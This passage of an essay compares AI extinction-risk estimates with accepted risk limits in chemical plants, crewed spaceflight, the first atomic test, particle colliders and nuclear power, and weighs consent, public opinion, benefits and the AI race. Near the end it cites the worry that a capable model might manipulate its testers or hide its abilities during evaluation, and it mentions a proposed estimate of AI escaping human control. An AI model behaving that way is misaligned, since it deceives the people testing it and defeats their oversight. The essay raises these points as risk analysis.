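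An owner has to calculate how far a worst-case release could spread, however unlikely it is. For the more hazardous processes, the owner must also analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, train staff, maintain equipment and investigate incidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a similar standard to protect workers. Neither agency sets a limit for all plants on the yearly probability of death or of a major release, and the refinery ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is company practice.

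Under rules of this kind, an inspector can penalise a company for a disconnected flare, like the one at Bhopal, without calculating how it affects the risk, and the company cannot defend itself with a favourable estimate. But the rules don't define how safe a plant must be, so two plants with complete paperwork can have very different chances of killing their neighbours.

The demands can also change with the government. EPA expanded the program in 2024 and proposed in February 2026 to undo much of the expansion. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would change, among other things, the duty of some plants to analyse safer technologies. In an August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane counted 14 issues in the proposal and expected a final rule later in the year.

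A critic who says that AI would fail the chemical industry's standards therefore has to say which country's standard they mean. Hubinger's estimate is far above the British limit for a member of the public and about ten thousand times the Dutch one. American federal law sets no equivalent limit, but an American plant owner who knew that a process could kill the neighbours and had no safeguard against it would be breaking the law, regardless of the accident's estimated probability.

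## Crewed spaceflight and the first atomic test

Some official risk limits are much looser than those for chemical works and airliners. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a commercial flight to the International Space Station, and the Space Shuttle was even more dangerous. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, scientists on the project asked whether it might end the world, and one of the scientists in charge reportedly decided to accept a chance of at most three in a million.

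### A limit for volunteers

NASA wrote the 1 in 270 limit into its contracts with Boeing and SpaceX. It covers a whole 210-day mission, including launch and re-entry, according to *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*. The limit counts permanent disability as well as death, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* gives a further limit of 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry. This limit applies to each separately, so that a company cannot offset a riskier return with a very safe launch, according to Boing Boing (2011). A spacecraft that only just met both would have a risk of about 1 in 250 from launch and re-entry alone, which exceeds the overall limit. In orbit, the main danger is a collision with a micrometeorite or a piece of debris.

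An astronaut who spent a full year on such missions would face a risk of about 0.64%, or 1 in 155. The annual equivalent of Hubinger's 10% is about a hundred times HSE's limit for a member of the public, but only 1.6 times the astronaut's risk. People in at least one other field therefore accept odds of roughly this size.

However, NASA accepts these odds for only a handful of people. With a crew of four, its limit allows an average of 0.015 deaths per mission, while Hubinger's estimate implies an average of 84 million deaths a year. Astronauts also volunteer, and SpaceNews reported that the first two to fly SpaceX's Crew Dragon said they understood and accepted the risks, though they did not think a single number could capture them. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares the AI companies against NASA's limit and notes that most people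 exposed to the risk from AI, unlike astronauts, have never agreed to it.

Boeing and SpaceX struggled to meet even this limit. During development, NASA's safety advisers found that neither company had yet met it, according to *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*. The same article puts the Shuttle's risk at 1 in 90 when it retired in 2011. NASA later recorded that Boeing met the requirement in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020.

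### The Shuttle's official odds

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, Feynman wrote, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

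Data supported the engineers. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, that great care might get the rate below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each Shuttle had two such rockets. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew and that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

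Managers also treated past luck as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the rockets' joints. The erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and he compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

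He offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to protect NASA's funding, or they may have believed the figure, which would mean they were hardly communicating with their own engineers. Either explanation could apply to any organisation whose official view of a risk is more optimistic than its staff's, including some AI companies.

Consent is also a weaker justification for a risk when the official estimate is too low. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was among those killed on Challenger. Feynman thought she was more aware of the true risk than NASA's managers suggested, but he blamed them for encouraging ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner.

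The Shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, the second when *Columbia* broke up in 2003. For each estimate, the table shows how likely at least two losses would have been if that estimate had been correct for every flight. The second and fourth estimates come from the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
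|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| NASA before *Challenger*, as a later Shuttle director recalled | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Working engineers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Contractor's study just after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 | 52% |

Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. A NASA safety office later used three decades of flight experience to estimate the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was *Challenger*'s final flight (collectSPACE). Those odds imply two or three losses in the first 25 flights, and there was one. One loss or none would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the estimate is plausible, though it may be somewhat too high. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011)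 adds that the risk hardly fell during those flights. NASA made large improvements only after the accidents had exposed the main dangers.

Even a detailed assessment just before *Challenger*'s last flight in 1986 would have found only about a fifth of the actual risk, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The rest came from hazards that analysts either did not know about or underrated. If the same ratio held for a new spacecraft whose calculated risk was exactly at the 1 in 270 limit, the actual risk would be about 1 in 54.

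Insiders' calculations can also be much too pessimistic. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* recounts that during the Apollo programme NASA paid General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home, and General Electric put it below 5%. NASA succeeded in six of its seven attempts. If each attempt had had a 5% chance, the probability of at least six successes would have been about 1 in 10 million. The episode helped to put NASA off numerical risk assessment, which is partly why the Shuttle's managers had so little to check their optimism against.

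*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likens the engineers who warned about *Challenger* to those who warn about AI. It answers the objection that the engineers had objective probabilities by arguing that the difference is one of degree, because nobody had run large statistical trials for *Challenger* either. That is fair for the seals that failed, but the engineers could at least count thousands of earlier rocket flights. AI researchers have no comparable record of superintelligent systems.

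### Compton's three in a million

Some of the scientists developing the atomic bomb at Los Alamos worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to set off more before the heat escaped, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everything on Earth.

The limit of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, the leader of the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory. In her account, quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Compton said that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less". He also told her it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk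 ending mankind.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". When Kent asked him about it in 2000, Bethe answered through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*).

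The written analysis, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, supports Bethe's account of where the number came from. The three physicists found no reason to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and thought a reaction that consumed the whole atmosphere even less likely. They judged hydrogen in steam thrown up from the oceans to be less dangerous. They conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. But Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found no estimate of the risk in the report and nothing from which anyone could derive one.

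Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and apparently never corrected it, so Kent infers that he did say it. Even so, the limit comes from one man's recollection, reported second-hand about 14 years after the test. It was never project or government policy, and the public did not know about the risk at the time.

The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths, the average toll if people could take the same gamble many times. Compton was willing to accept that risk in a war against Nazi Germany. The figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

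Compton's limit applied to a single decision, so it should be compared with Hubinger's full 10% estimate rather than a yearly rate. That estimate is about 33,000 times the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% falls below some industrial limits when spread over the years to 2100, but it is still more than a thousand times Compton's limit.

### Would the colliders destroy the Earth?

In 1999 journalists and members of the public began asking whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could destroy the planet. Physicists paid most attention to "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched into more of themselves. Theory suggested that dangerous strangelets could not exist, and two groups also looked for evidence that did not depend entirely on theory.

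Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, sometimes in collisions much like those planned at Brookhaven. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would be gone. A committee appointed by Brookhaven used the Moon's survival to calculate upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life. The bounds in its revised report ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, used the rate at which stars explode to calculate a bound of 2 in 100 million.

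Kent accepted that the real risk might well be zero, but he objected to how the physicists judged their bounds. The Brookhaven committee had at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, but by then the US government had authorised the experiment, partly on the basis of the original report. The CERN group said its bound showed the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the true risk equalled the bound, however, a run that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

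Kent preferred to calculate expected deaths by multiplying each bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion. This gives up to 120 expected deaths for the CERN group's bound and up to 60,000 for the weakest of the Brookhaven committee's revised bounds. He argued that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the CERN bound was not reassuring by itself. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called this multiplication "absurd".

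He gave no better way to weigh the harm, at least in the remark that Kent quotes. A stronger objection is that Kent's method ignores benefits. Kent partly agreed, but replied that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible, and that nobody had argued that the collider's benefits justified its risk. Supporters of AI do defend it by its benefits, but they would have to weigh those against 800 million expected deaths on Hubinger's estimate, or 30 million on the superforecasters'.

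Kent also derived a limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which did not accept more than a 1 in a million yearly chance of an accident that would typically kill about five people. For an accident that would kill everyone, the equivalent limit is 1 in a quadrillion a year, and counting future generations makes it 10 million times stricter. He acknowledged that such limits might be too strict once benefits are included. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a much looser "asteroid test", which would permit any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent rejected it because the existence of one risk does not justify adding another, just as a company that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that far more die naturally.

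### When the argument itself may be wrong

When CERN's Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, critics worried that it might create microscopic black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would have made similar ones that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see.

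The two published no probability, but Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). As with the extinction limits extrapolated from chemical sites, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning matters more than the number itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a formula. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the safety argument being sound:

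P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts that chance at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

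Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals do. In 1954, Los Alamos's own designers predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

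The Brookhaven safety case had a flaw too. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. The flaw turned out to be harmless, since after correcting for it they still got a bound on the risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

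Ord and colleagues concluded that CERN should not treat its latest safety report as final. They supposed that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of that quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit, and they thought it overbold to assume so without further argument. A physicist could reply that 0.15% is already very high for a disaster that needs several speculative pieces of physics to be true at once, and that a flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger.

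For AI, the formula is mainly a reason to distrust very small risk estimates. A company that calculated a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe would have to show that its method was almost certainly right. But doubt about the reasoning behind an estimate near 10% can lower it as easily as raise it. Someone who sees a 50% chance that the argument for a 10% risk is sound, and who would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%, should estimate about 5%.

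### The "Compton constant"

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, applied the atomic precedent to AI in 2025. With three of his students, he proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He argued that companies cannot just say "we feel good about it", and hoped that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

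The name is confusing because Compton's three in a million was a limit, whereas Tegmark's constant is an estimate. It is the probability of losing control of the AI if somebody builds it, and some people might survive that. The Guardian also misstates Compton's figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter than what Buck reported.

The Guardian's article includes no reply from an AI company. One obvious reply to the proposal is Christiano's later remark that there is no quantitative model to consult. Even the atomic scientists, who understood the relevant physics well, produced no probability that Bethe would accept. But a company could learn something from trying, as nuclear engineers do when they use an event tree to find a weak point in a plant, even if the plant's total risk remains uncertain. Agreement between companies would be good evidence only if they used independent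 methods, since companies that share assumptions can make the same mistake.

A calculated risk would also need a limit to compare it with, and very few people have proposed one for AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his "might be as high as" 2%, if in return humanity learned the answers to its greatest questions. AI Impacts calculates that this would mean about 160 million expected deaths, compared with 7,000 for Compton's limit. After the collider dispute, Kent advised agreeing on the limit before the experiment and including experts with no stake in it. Following that advice would rule out letting AI companies both calculate the risk and set the limit themselves.

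## The Russian roulette and "no other industry" arguments

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, bases his limit for extinction risk on a limit for nuclear power. In late 2025 he told Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that the factor was much larger, "10 to 50 million", according to Mint (2026).

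### Correcting the calculation

Dividing 10% and 50% by one in 100 million gives exactly 10 million and 50 million. Russell had just mentioned public estimates of 10–20% from AI companies and private ones of 60–70% from engineers at leading labs, so he probably used numbers in that range. Those estimates cover a decade or more, or have no stated period, while the nuclear figure covers one year. The February factor therefore comes from dividing a risk over many years by a yearly limit.

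The smaller factor from 2025 may not contain this mistake, because it fits an AI risk of 0.1% a year, about the annual equivalent of 10% over a century. But it also fits simply dividing 1% and 10% by the meltdown figure, so it is unclear how Russell arrived at it.

If the AI estimates cover ten years, 10% becomes 1.05% a year and 25% becomes 2.8% a year. These annual risks are roughly one to three million times as high as one in 100 million. The gap is still enormous, though Russell's February range was about ten times too high.

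The nuclear figure Russell starts from matters more than the period. No regulator sets one in ten million as a limit on meltdowns, and he has not always used it. In Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, he puts the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million a year. The table applies his method to three starting figures, setting each extinction limit at a tenth of the meltdown figure. The last three columns show how many times too high each AI estimate would be.

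| Yearly meltdown figure | Extinction limit | 10% over ten years | 25% over ten years | Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Russell, usually) | 1 in 100 million | 1.05 million | 2.8 million | 4,900 |
| 1 in a million (Russell, in Koch) | 1 in 10 million | 105,000 | 280,000 | 490 |
| 1 in 10,000 (NRC core damage benchmark) | 1 in 100,000 | 1,050 | 2,800 | 5 |

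All nine results are above the limit, though the last is close enough that a small change in the assumptions could reverse it.

The nuclear figures also apply to a single reactor, while the AI estimates cover the world. If each of about 440 reactors has a yearly chance of one in ten million, their combined yearly chance is about 1 in 23,000. An extinction limit ten times stricter would be 1 in 230,000 a year, and the 10% estimate would exceed it by a factor of about 2,400. With the NRC benchmark, the same method gives a worldwide extinction limit of 0.43% a year, or about 4% a decade, a limit hardly anyone would defend.

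That absurd result comes from the weakest step in Russell's calculation, which makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, even though a meltdown may kill nobody. He gives no reason for this ratio, and the limits chemical regulators set for large accidents would make it far larger. Because he starts from a strict nuclear limit but adjusts it leniently for the greater harm, his calculation can't show precisely how far AI is from an acceptable level of risk.

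### One chamber in six

A round of Russian roulette, played with one bullet in a six-shot revolver, carries a 1 in 6 chance of death, or about 17%. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord used the game to describe the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He put the total risk from all causes, including pandemics and nuclear war, at 1 in 6 and the part due to AI at 1 in 10. A 1 in 6 risk over a century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year.

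In an interview at the same summit in New Delhi, Russell used the comparison to accuse governments of a "total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). His remark combines three claims: that the odds of disaster are high, that the people at risk never agreed to it, and that the companies taking the risk stand to gain from it.

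The odds in Russian roulette are similar to many insiders' estimates. A 10% risk corresponds to a revolver with ten chambers and a 25% risk to one with four. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which covers the period to 2100, corresponds to about 260 chambers. The comparison also makes the AI risk look more certain than it is, because the odds in Russian roulette can be calculated from the number of chambers.

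Even a small risk becomes large when it is taken repeatedly. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who said he might accept a 2% risk of extinction in return for AI's benefits, calls the highest such risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying this limit to one model at a time. If 2% were acceptable for one release, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one and for every rival's releases too. After 35 releases at 2% each, extinction would be more likely than survival. In Russian roulette, death becomes more likely than survival after four pulls if the player spins the cylinder before each one.

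Both results assume that the risk from each release is independent of the others. If the danger depends mainly on whether one widely used training method produces safe systems, the risks share a cause, and the total risk rises more slowly. A company would still have to count the risk from the whole series, as an airline would for its whole fleet.

AI executives risk their own lives too, but each is only one of 8 billion people at risk and would own far more than one eight-billionth of the wealth from AI. This gives them an incentive to take more risk than the public would choose. But customers would also benefit, and some might gain a cure for a fatal disease.

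In The Straits Times' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell says he believes that each of the main chief executives wants to "disarm" but would be fired by investors for doing so alone. Some told him this privately, so outsiders can't check it. If he is right, a chief executive who left the race would be replaced by someone who would continue it, which is why he blames governments for allowing it.

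### Consent

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the AI companies to a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a drawbridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The promised benefits of AI are much greater, but it also endangers many more people, and nobody knows the probability. Unlike the driver, the AI companies don't ask the people they put at risk.

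It is harder to say what asking for consent would mean for AI than for medicine. A patient can refuse an operation, but Häggström accepts that this model cannot simply be extended to projects that affect everyone, because almost no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that a procedure without a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says nothing of the kind exists at present.

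Other industries also rely on collective consent. For example, Parliament and ministers considered the risk to people living near the industrial sites on Canvey Island. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checked AI companies' safety policies for something similar. For one developer, it found no evidence that the company had asked the public or a regulator how much risk was acceptable, or had justified any departure from the norms of other industries.

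People can object to this without sharing Russell's fears. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also calls for democratic deliberation on acceptable levels of harm to human life, but it describes existential risks as speculative. It accuses both the companies and AI safety organisations of skewing the choice of risk limits.

### What chance would the public accept?

Very few surveys have asked people what probability of catastrophe they would accept. An Australian survey of 933 people came close. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports three of its results:

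- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

The first two answers are hard to reconcile. If half of the respondents rejected a 1% risk, up to half may have been willing to take it, and 1% is far above the risk an airline passenger faces. People may answer differently when a question spells out the benefits, or they may have little sense of the difference between 1% and one in a million. The survey supports the claim that most people want AI to be much safer than insiders expect, but it doesn't support any particular risk limit.

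The factor of 4,000 in Noetel's title appears to compare average yearly deaths. For a population of 8 billion, the superforecasters' medians of 0.38% for extinction and about 2% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity imply at least 43 million expected deaths by 2100, or about 580,000 a year. That is roughly 4,000 times Noetel's figure of about 150 deaths a year on commercial flights. The same calculation with the AI specialists' forecasts gives a factor of about 28,000, close to the 30,000 he attributes to experts. Averaging is a reasonable way to weigh the harm, but it represents a small chance of losing everyone as a steady yearly toll, which would not occur in any actual year.

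American polls mostly measure what people fear and which policy they prefer. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report on a poll of 2,100 American adults in September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 48% wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue. At least 15% therefore saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most preferred safety measures to either a ban or letting companies act freely.

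Support for a pause seems to depend on the wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% of respondents wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such a policy, and its question included an end point for the pause, which may have made the pause easier to support.

### The general argument, premise by premise

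People who say that no other industry would accept the risks of AI are usually making an argument like this:

1. Other dangerous industries must keep the chance of killing many people very low.
2. People who build AI say there is a 10% chance or more that it will kill everyone.
3. The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before society can accept it.
4. Nothing about AI justifies treating it more leniently.
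5. Society should therefore not accept the present risk from AI.

The claim that "no other industry would accept this" is too strong if it is only about the odds, but it is well supported if it also takes into account the size of the harm and the lack of consent. The United States has no general numerical risk limit for chemical plants, many nuclear risk figures are not binding, and NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing a crew of volunteers. But no regulator knowingly allows a company to expose even one town, against its will, to a 1% yearly chance that everyone there will die.

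Many insiders give estimates of 10% or more, but others with relevant expertise do not. Sarah Erfani, a professor at the University of Melbourne who appeared on a panel with Russell, told Mint that she doesn't expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". The argument also works with much lower estimates. HSE's limit for a member of the public comes to about 0.1% over a decade, so anyone who thinks AI is more likely than that to kill everybody within ten years puts the risk above the limit. Critics who consider all such estimates baseless raise a separate objection, because they reject the argument's premise.

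The third premise resembles a principle that the philosopher Huw Price defends in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Price says that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms.

Price derives a rule about the burden of proof from this principle. A hospital emergency room treats many patients for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is so much worse. A criminal court, by contrast, lets some guilty people go because it considers convicting an innocent person the worse mistake. If AI might kill everyone, wrongly dismissing the danger would be far worse than wrongly investigating it. Price concludes that those who want to dismiss the danger have much more to prove than those who want to investigate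 it.

He also suggests a very rough ceiling for the risk. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he thinks the acceptable risk for species-threatening AI should be no higher. He does not say what should count as a flight for AI. If it is a year, Hubinger's estimate is about 105,000 times the ceiling, and if it is the whole development of AI, a million times.

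The principle gives a direction but no number, and it needs a lower cut-off. Häggström points out that crossing a street might start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, with a probability he would put above 10⁻³⁰, yet nobody stays at home for that reason. Multiplying a one-in-a-million risk by 8 billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this result deserves serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny chances of vast harm. This difficulty matters for Price's ceiling and Russell's one in a billion, but much less for a 10% risk.

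Price's principle also does not establish the premise, because it concerns when a risk is small enough to ignore. A government can take a risk seriously and still decide that the benefits justify it, so the argument must also address the benefits.

### Could the benefits justify more risk?

Regulators accept more risk from activities that bring large benefits, up to a point, and AI might bring larger benefits than any earlier technology. Aaronson accepted a 2% risk partly because humanity faces many other dangers and AI might protect it from them.

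Ord's figures can be used to test this reason. If the risk from AI is 1 in 10 and the total risk is 1 in 6, the other dangers pose a risk of about 7% over the century, assuming they are independent of AI. An AI that eliminated all of that risk would still not offset a 10% risk of its own. It would offset Aaronson's 2% if it eliminated a little more than a quarter of that risk.

Humanity could also build advanced AI later, rather than now or never. On the same figures, a ten-year delay would expose humanity to about 0.8% extra risk from other causes. The delay in the Australian survey, which lowered the AI risk from 5% to 0.5%, would be well worth that extra risk.

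*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who cares about everyone's consumption now and in the future. Even when the risk of extinction looks almost negligible, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it. The planner would give up more if AI made the economy grow faster, because extinction would then destroy a richer future. In this model, the promise of more wealth is therefore a weak argument for accepting more risk.

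Saving lives is a better one. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 600 million would die during a ten-year delay. Lowering the risk of extinction by 4.5 percentage points would save, on average, 360 million people alive today. If advanced AI could prevent more than 60% of deaths from the day it arrived, the delay would lose more lives than it saved.

To reach that conclusion, one has to believe that AI would overcome most disease and ageing almost at once, and give no weight to future generations. Both assumptions are hard to defend, but someone who holds them could accept every number in Russell's calculation and still want to go ahead. The case for speed is even stronger for people who are already dying, which is one reason they and their healthy neighbours might disagree about the right limit.

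Even large benefits would not determine who should decide whether to take the risk. HSE allows a risk in its top band only for exceptional reasons, and companies cannot decide for themselves whether their reasons qualify.

### Would one company's restraint help?

A chemical company that shuts a dangerous plant removes the danger to its neighbours, but an AI company that stops work may only let its competitors catch up. If it was the most careful of them, the total risk could even rise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the companies as stuck in a collective action problem. It reports that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying it would happen without him.

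This is a serious objection to telling one company to stop, but a poor one to a limit on the whole industry. Safety rules for airliners bind both Boeing and Airbus, so neither can win customers by skimping on the safety those rules require. Häggström allows that "someone else will do it" may explain the companies' behaviour, but he denies that it excuses them. He compares their behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do so.

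The objection can also let every company leave out the risk that they create together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many AI organisations increasingly rely on "marginal risk", the difference between their own risk and a chosen baseline. Suppose five companies together create a 10% risk, and each uses as its baseline a world in which the other four carry on. Each could then truthfully report that it adds almost no risk. No chemical plant regulator would let the operators of five neighbouring plants assess the risk to a town this way.

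A rule in one country could leave foreign developers free to continue. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. This gives reason to expect them to negotiate, but they may estimate the risk differently, and each side would need to trust or verify the other's restraint. Companies cannot easily solve the problem by private agreement either. Kommersant observes that a joint slowdown by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might look like collusion and break American antitrust law.

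### Estimates that assume present policy

Some estimates assume that nobody does anything more about the danger. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on AI risks and asked them to assume "business as usual", in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risk. Christiano's "coin flip", likewise, applied only to the fastest and easiest way of developing AI. Such a figure can fall if people act, so it is wrong to describe it as a risk that society has already accepted.

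But engineers also use risk estimates this way. They calculate how often a reactor's core would be damaged without an extra pump, and use the result to decide whether to install one. A high estimate under present policy is therefore a reason to change the policy. It is an objection to the argument only if better measures are already on the way, and someone would have to show that those measures are enough.

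Hubinger stated no such condition. If his 10% estimate already accounts for the measures he expects, the risk under present policy is higher, and the remaining 10% will be harder to remove.

### Limits for plants that already exist

The industrial limits mostly apply to working plants and aircraft, while the AI estimates concern systems that nobody has built. Price acknowledges the same difference between AI and the Shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* the day before the launch had designed the parts that failed, whereas no one can inspect a superintelligence the way they could inspect those parts.

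Nuclear regulators, however, examine a reactor's design before it receives fuel. A 10% catastrophe estimate for an unfinished AI system is likewise a reason not to switch it on until the estimate has fallen, though it doesn't justify forbidding all research on the system.

For AI it may be hard to tell when that moment has come. Häggström points out that a company has to run a model to test it, so a model that could manipulate people might manipulate the staff testing it. A capable enough model might also hide its abilities during the tests. Russell told Whitworth that the whole world would be boarding an aeroplane that never lands and "has to work perfectly for ever" without a test flight. He exaggerates somewhat, since developers can learn from weaker models, but those lessons may not apply to a system much more capable than any before it.

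Price adds that *Challenger*'s engineers had an institution to report to, though it failed them. AI had no equivalent body when he wrote in 2023. He thought responsibility had to be shared more widely in the meantime, including by scientific journals such as *Nature*.

### Regulate, demand proof or stop

Someone who accepts the argument still has to decide what to do about the risk, and each possible answer requires a further premise.

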